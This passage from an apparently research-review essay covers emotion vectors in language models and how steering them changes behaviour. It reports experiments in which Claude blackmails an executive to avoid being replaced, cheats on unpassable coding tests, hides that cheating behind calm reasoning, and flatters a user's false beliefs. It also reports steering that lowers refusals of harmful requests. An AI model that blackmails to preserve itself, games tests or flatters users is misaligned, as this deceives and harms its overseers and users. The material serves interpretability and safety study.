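Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then converted the choices into Elo scores. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

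They then added a vector to the model's activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the Elo formula, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would now win 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the shift in scores correlated strongly (0.85) with the vector's original correlation with preference.

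Adding the "hostile" vector to the words "format data into tables" changes the model's choice, but it may not change the model's preferences. The vector might make the model treat the task itself as hostile, and the same preferences would then give the task a lower score.

Two further experiments concerned misconduct. In the first, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. It could admit this or cheat, for example by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. In the second, the model acted as a company's email assistant. It learned that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. This experiment used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

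The table gives results for one of the coding tasks and one version of the blackmail scenario. The strengths are fractions of the typical size of the model's activity at that layer.

| Steering | Cheated on the coding task | Blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| "Desperate" added, 0.05 | 100% | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted, 0.05 | 100% | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted, 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
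| "Calm" added, 0.05 | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the model's cheating rate rose from about 5% with the "desperate" direction strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. The steered model's written reasoning could look entirely composed while it cheated, so someone monitoring only the text would have had no warning. Monitoring the model's internal activity might have provided one.

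Some effects depended on the strength of the intervention. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. An operator who looked only at the blackmail rate would have counted the stronger intervention as an improvement.

Steering can also reduce one fault while increasing another. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't, and subtracting these vectors made it harsher. In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but with "loving" added it called the paintings a gift. Adding "calm" reduced blackmail but increased sycophancy, so no setting of that vector was best for both.

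### No lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors in Claude track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, and that the same vectors represent emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in a story. They found no equivalent of the persistent evaluative state that designers usually imagine, such as a robot's danger axis that stays high until the danger has passed. In the blackmail scenario, activity on the "desperate" vector jumped when the model read the executive's plea to keep his affair private, and it was high again when the model planned its threat. The level of activity alone couldn't distinguish the two cases.

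The researchers also looked directly for a lasting emotional state. They wrote dialogues in which a character felt one of 15 emotions but might hide it or talk about something else, and trained a probe to identify the emotion. The probe was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. When they ran it on ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of their dialogues.

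A lasting state could still exist in a form that these probes don't detect. A transformer can also attend to earlier text, so it could recover a character's mood when it is relevant without storing it continuously.

### Replications and their limits

Several groups have tested whether the same structure appears in other models. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used labelled texts to make vectors for 27 emotions in three open models. In the Llama model, one principal component matched valence well, but none matched arousal closely. They therefore combined several components into an axis for each dimension, fitted to the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words. The fit was good, as expected for axes derived from those ratings. A better test used human ratings of 44,728 separate words.

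| Comparison | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues, top two components, 45 words | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Sun and colleagues, best single component, 27 emotions | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Sun and colleagues, fitted axes, 27 emotions | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Sun and colleagues, fitted axes, 44,728 words | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Valence holds up on new words, while arousal nearly disappears. The researchers point out that arousal depends on context, which an isolated word lacks.

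Steering along the fitted arousal axis nevertheless had large effects. On a set of harmful requests, Llama's refusals fell from 86.5% to 59.5% with more arousal and rose to 93.5% with less. Steering along random directions had almost no effect. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that words typical of refusals, such as "can't", lie towards the unpleasant and calm side of the model's emotion space, so steering changes how likely the model is to produce them. This explanation does not involve any evaluation of the request. When the researchers stopped the model from updating the scores of 21 words typical of either refusals or helpful answers as it wrote, refusals fell to 26% without any steering. Doing the same to 21 random words changed nothing.

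This explanation might also apply to some of Anthropic's results, though it is less plausible for a blackmail plan that develops over many paragraphs. The two studies' results on sycophancy also seem to conflict, because it increased with more arousal in Llama but also with added "calm" in Claude. "Calm" is pleasant as well as low in arousal, and the tests were different, so both results may be right. A developer who lowered arousal to reduce flattery could still end up with more flattery.

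Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, measured the distance between two emotions by how easily a classifier could tell them apart using a model's activity. A two-dimensional map drawn from these distances matched human valence and arousal ratings to a statistically significant degree in 36 of 42 layers of one model and 17 of 32 layers of another. However, by one measure the distances in the first model occupied about 17 dimensions, out of a maximum of 19 for 20 emotions, so a two-dimensional map omits most of the structure. Part of that spread may be an artefact, because the classifier's average accuracy was above 90% in every layer of that model. Many of the distances were therefore probably similar, which would leave few dominant dimensions to find.

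To test whether models only detect emotion words, Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, gave six models 96 short scenes that contained none. In one, a kitchen table is laid for two, one plate is untouched, the coffee is cold, and a small urn stands beside a photograph. Probes distinguished the emotional scenes from neutral ones essentially perfectly. They were slightly worse at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed than with ordinary emotional texts, by 5–7% in the smallest models and 1–2% in the larger ones. Detecting emotion words can't explain these results. However, Keeman wrote all the scenes, and another writer's might be less typical of each emotion.

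Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the work to models that process images in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They made vectors for six emotions from stories, photographs of faces and artificial scenes. Within each model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion pointed in only loosely similar directions, but adding either one had much the same effect on how the model interpreted a face. In one model, steering changed the reported emotion in 47% of photographs and the reported gender in only 2%.

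The raw vectors from different models were almost unrelated. After the researchers learned a translation between two models from ordinary photographs, without emotion labels, the vectors corresponded, and those from one model could steer the other. Valence was again more stable than arousal. The relations among the six emotions changed more with the source of the examples than with the model. With one collection of faces, disgust was nearer to happiness and fear nearer to anger, while with the others, disgust was mostly near anger and fear near surprise.

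### Do the starting words determine the result?

The main objection to these studies is that they begin with human emotion words. If researchers averaged a model's activity over stories set in each month of the year and looked for the main component, they would probably find an axis from winter to summer. This would show that the model has learned about seasons, but it wouldn't be evidence that the model makes decisions by season. Similarly, the largest difference among 171 emotion words is likely to be between pleasant and unpleasant ones. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves say that the valence and arousal pattern isn't surprising, and that a much simpler model of word meaning might show it too.

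Unsupervised methods, which look for structure without labels, should help answer the objection. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which emotion features found with sparse autoencoders formed a space organised by valence and arousal and predicted human ratings of words in several languages. This is better evidence because the autoencoder learns its features without emotion labels. But someone still has to pick out the emotion features, and valence is likely to be prominent among any features chosen that way. Choi and Weber report that their main findings also hold with a distance measure that needs no trained classifier, but they still sorted the texts by emotion label.

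Searches that start from decisions instead of words find features that look less human. The directions that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero's choice of moves were hard to describe in words, and the reward-model feature that GPT-4o labelled as ethical also responded to polite closing lines. No comparable search of a language agent's own choices has yet produced valence, arousal or a list of appraisals without someone looking for them.

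The objection weakens the geometric results more than the steering results. Starting from emotion words may guarantee a pleasant–unpleasant axis, but it doesn't guarantee that steering a model toward "desperate" will make it cheat. Sun and colleagues and Xing and colleagues found that random directions had little effect, so the steering effects don't come from just any disturbance to the network.

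The steering experiments don't show whether emotion is the best description of what changed. Sofroniew and colleagues say the same method could extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and they don't claim emotions are special. A vector for "last chance" or "strict deadline" might increase cheating just as much. Researchers could collect runs where an unsteered model cheated and runs where it didn't, find the direction that best separates them, and measure how much of it the 171 emotion vectors account for. If the vectors accounted for little of it, the model's decision would depend mainly on something else.

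### Appraisals inside language models

Appraisal dimensions would be more useful to a designer than emotion words, because they describe what is wrong with a situation. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used 6,800 descriptions of events. Each writer had also named the emotion they felt and rated 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was and whether someone else was responsible. The researchers trained a probe for each appraisal, then steered a small Llama model with the part of each appraisal's direction that didn't overlap with the others.

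Steering in layer 9 of 16 produced results that mostly followed appraisal theory. Increasing pleasantness led the model to infer joy or pride. Increasing others' responsibility led it to infer anger, and decreasing it led it to infer guilt. Steering in earlier layers had no psychologically sensible effect.

Intervening in later layers had no effect, although the probes detected appraisals most strongly there. The network still held the appraisal information in those layers but no longer used it for the decision in question. A designer who chose the layer with the most accurate probe could have measured appraisals correctly but been unable to change the decision by altering them.

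Tak and colleagues caution that the appraisals might only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or that emotions might influence the appraisals. They also steered only one model, with a billion parameters, and changed its judgement about a writer's feelings. Their results don't show that a model appraises its own situation to decide what to do.

Larger models can predict people's appraisals well without necessarily relying on them to predict emotions. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,000 personal stories whose writers explained their appraisals, rated them on 22 scales and reported their emotions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 predicted the writers' ratings slightly better than human readers did. The six models tested had the most difficulty with accountability, control and certainty, which people need in order to tell anger from guilt or fear. When the models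 had to use their own written appraisals, most of their predictions of emotional intensity got worse. Some models predicted emotions well, but their predictions changed little when the researchers changed the appraisals they were given, which suggests that these models associate situations directly with emotion words.

### What the results mean for the two theories

Constructionists can find support in how language models acquire emotion concepts. The models learn from text by people who already share the concepts, without a body or inherited emotion circuits. Sofroniew and colleagues note a resemblance to the theory of constructed emotion. The emotion vectors were present in much the same form before the training that turned the model into an assistant, so the model seems to have acquired them by learning to predict what people write.

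Much of the original evidence for core affect came from how people judge emotion words. If a network with no body arrives at roughly the same two dimensions, valence and arousal, from text, then the pattern can arise from the concepts alone, and word judgements are weak evidence for an underlying feeling.

Valence and arousal together also fail to predict what the steered model does. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence alone doesn't determine the effect. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail and adding "calm" reduced it, though both should shift the model toward pleasantness and low arousal. With "nervous" subtracted, the model reasoned confidently and had few moral reservations.

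An appraisal theorist might say that removing nervousness raised the model's sense of certainty and control. This is plausible, but it explains the result after the fact, and nobody measured those appraisals during the blackmail experiment. Text contains people's explanations of their emotions, including who was to blame and what could have been done, so a model trained on it would learn links between appraisals and emotions whether or not appraisals cause emotions in people. Evidence from language models therefore can't settle which of the two theories of human emotion is right, and the experiments don't test whether the models feel anything.

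### Reading axes afterwards or building them in

Premise 6 is harder to defend now than when Koh and colleagues ran their probes. Anthropic's researchers obtained 171 readable directions from a finished model, without redesigning it or giving up any performance in training, and some of those directions changed important behaviour. No designer could have routed all of that model's decisions through a list fixed in advance, but the researchers could add a word to their list whenever they thought of one.

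People still choose which dimensions to look for. A probe for danger needs labelled examples of danger, just as a bottleneck does, and a team that never thinks of upset bystanders won't look for them in either design. Reading axes from a representation after training lets the team choose the names later and revise them more easily. This helps when the list is incomplete, but the team can still leave things out.

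In a bottleneck model, every decision has to pass through the named axes, even if some of them leak. An emotion vector is only one influence among many that nobody has mapped, so a low reading for "desperate" doesn't rule out cheating for another reason. Operators who steer with an emotion vector also can't set it to its true value, as they could with a bottleneck axis, because nobody knows how desperate the model ought to be. They have to find a suitable strength by experiment and check for side effects such as flattery.

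Developers would also have to find or translate the directions again for each new model, because Xing and colleagues found that one model's vectors meant almost nothing in another until the researchers had learned a translation. Training a model against the readings could make them unreliable. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that penalising a model for expressing negative emotions might teach it to conceal them, and they suggest using the vectors to flag sharp rises in desperation or anger for human review.
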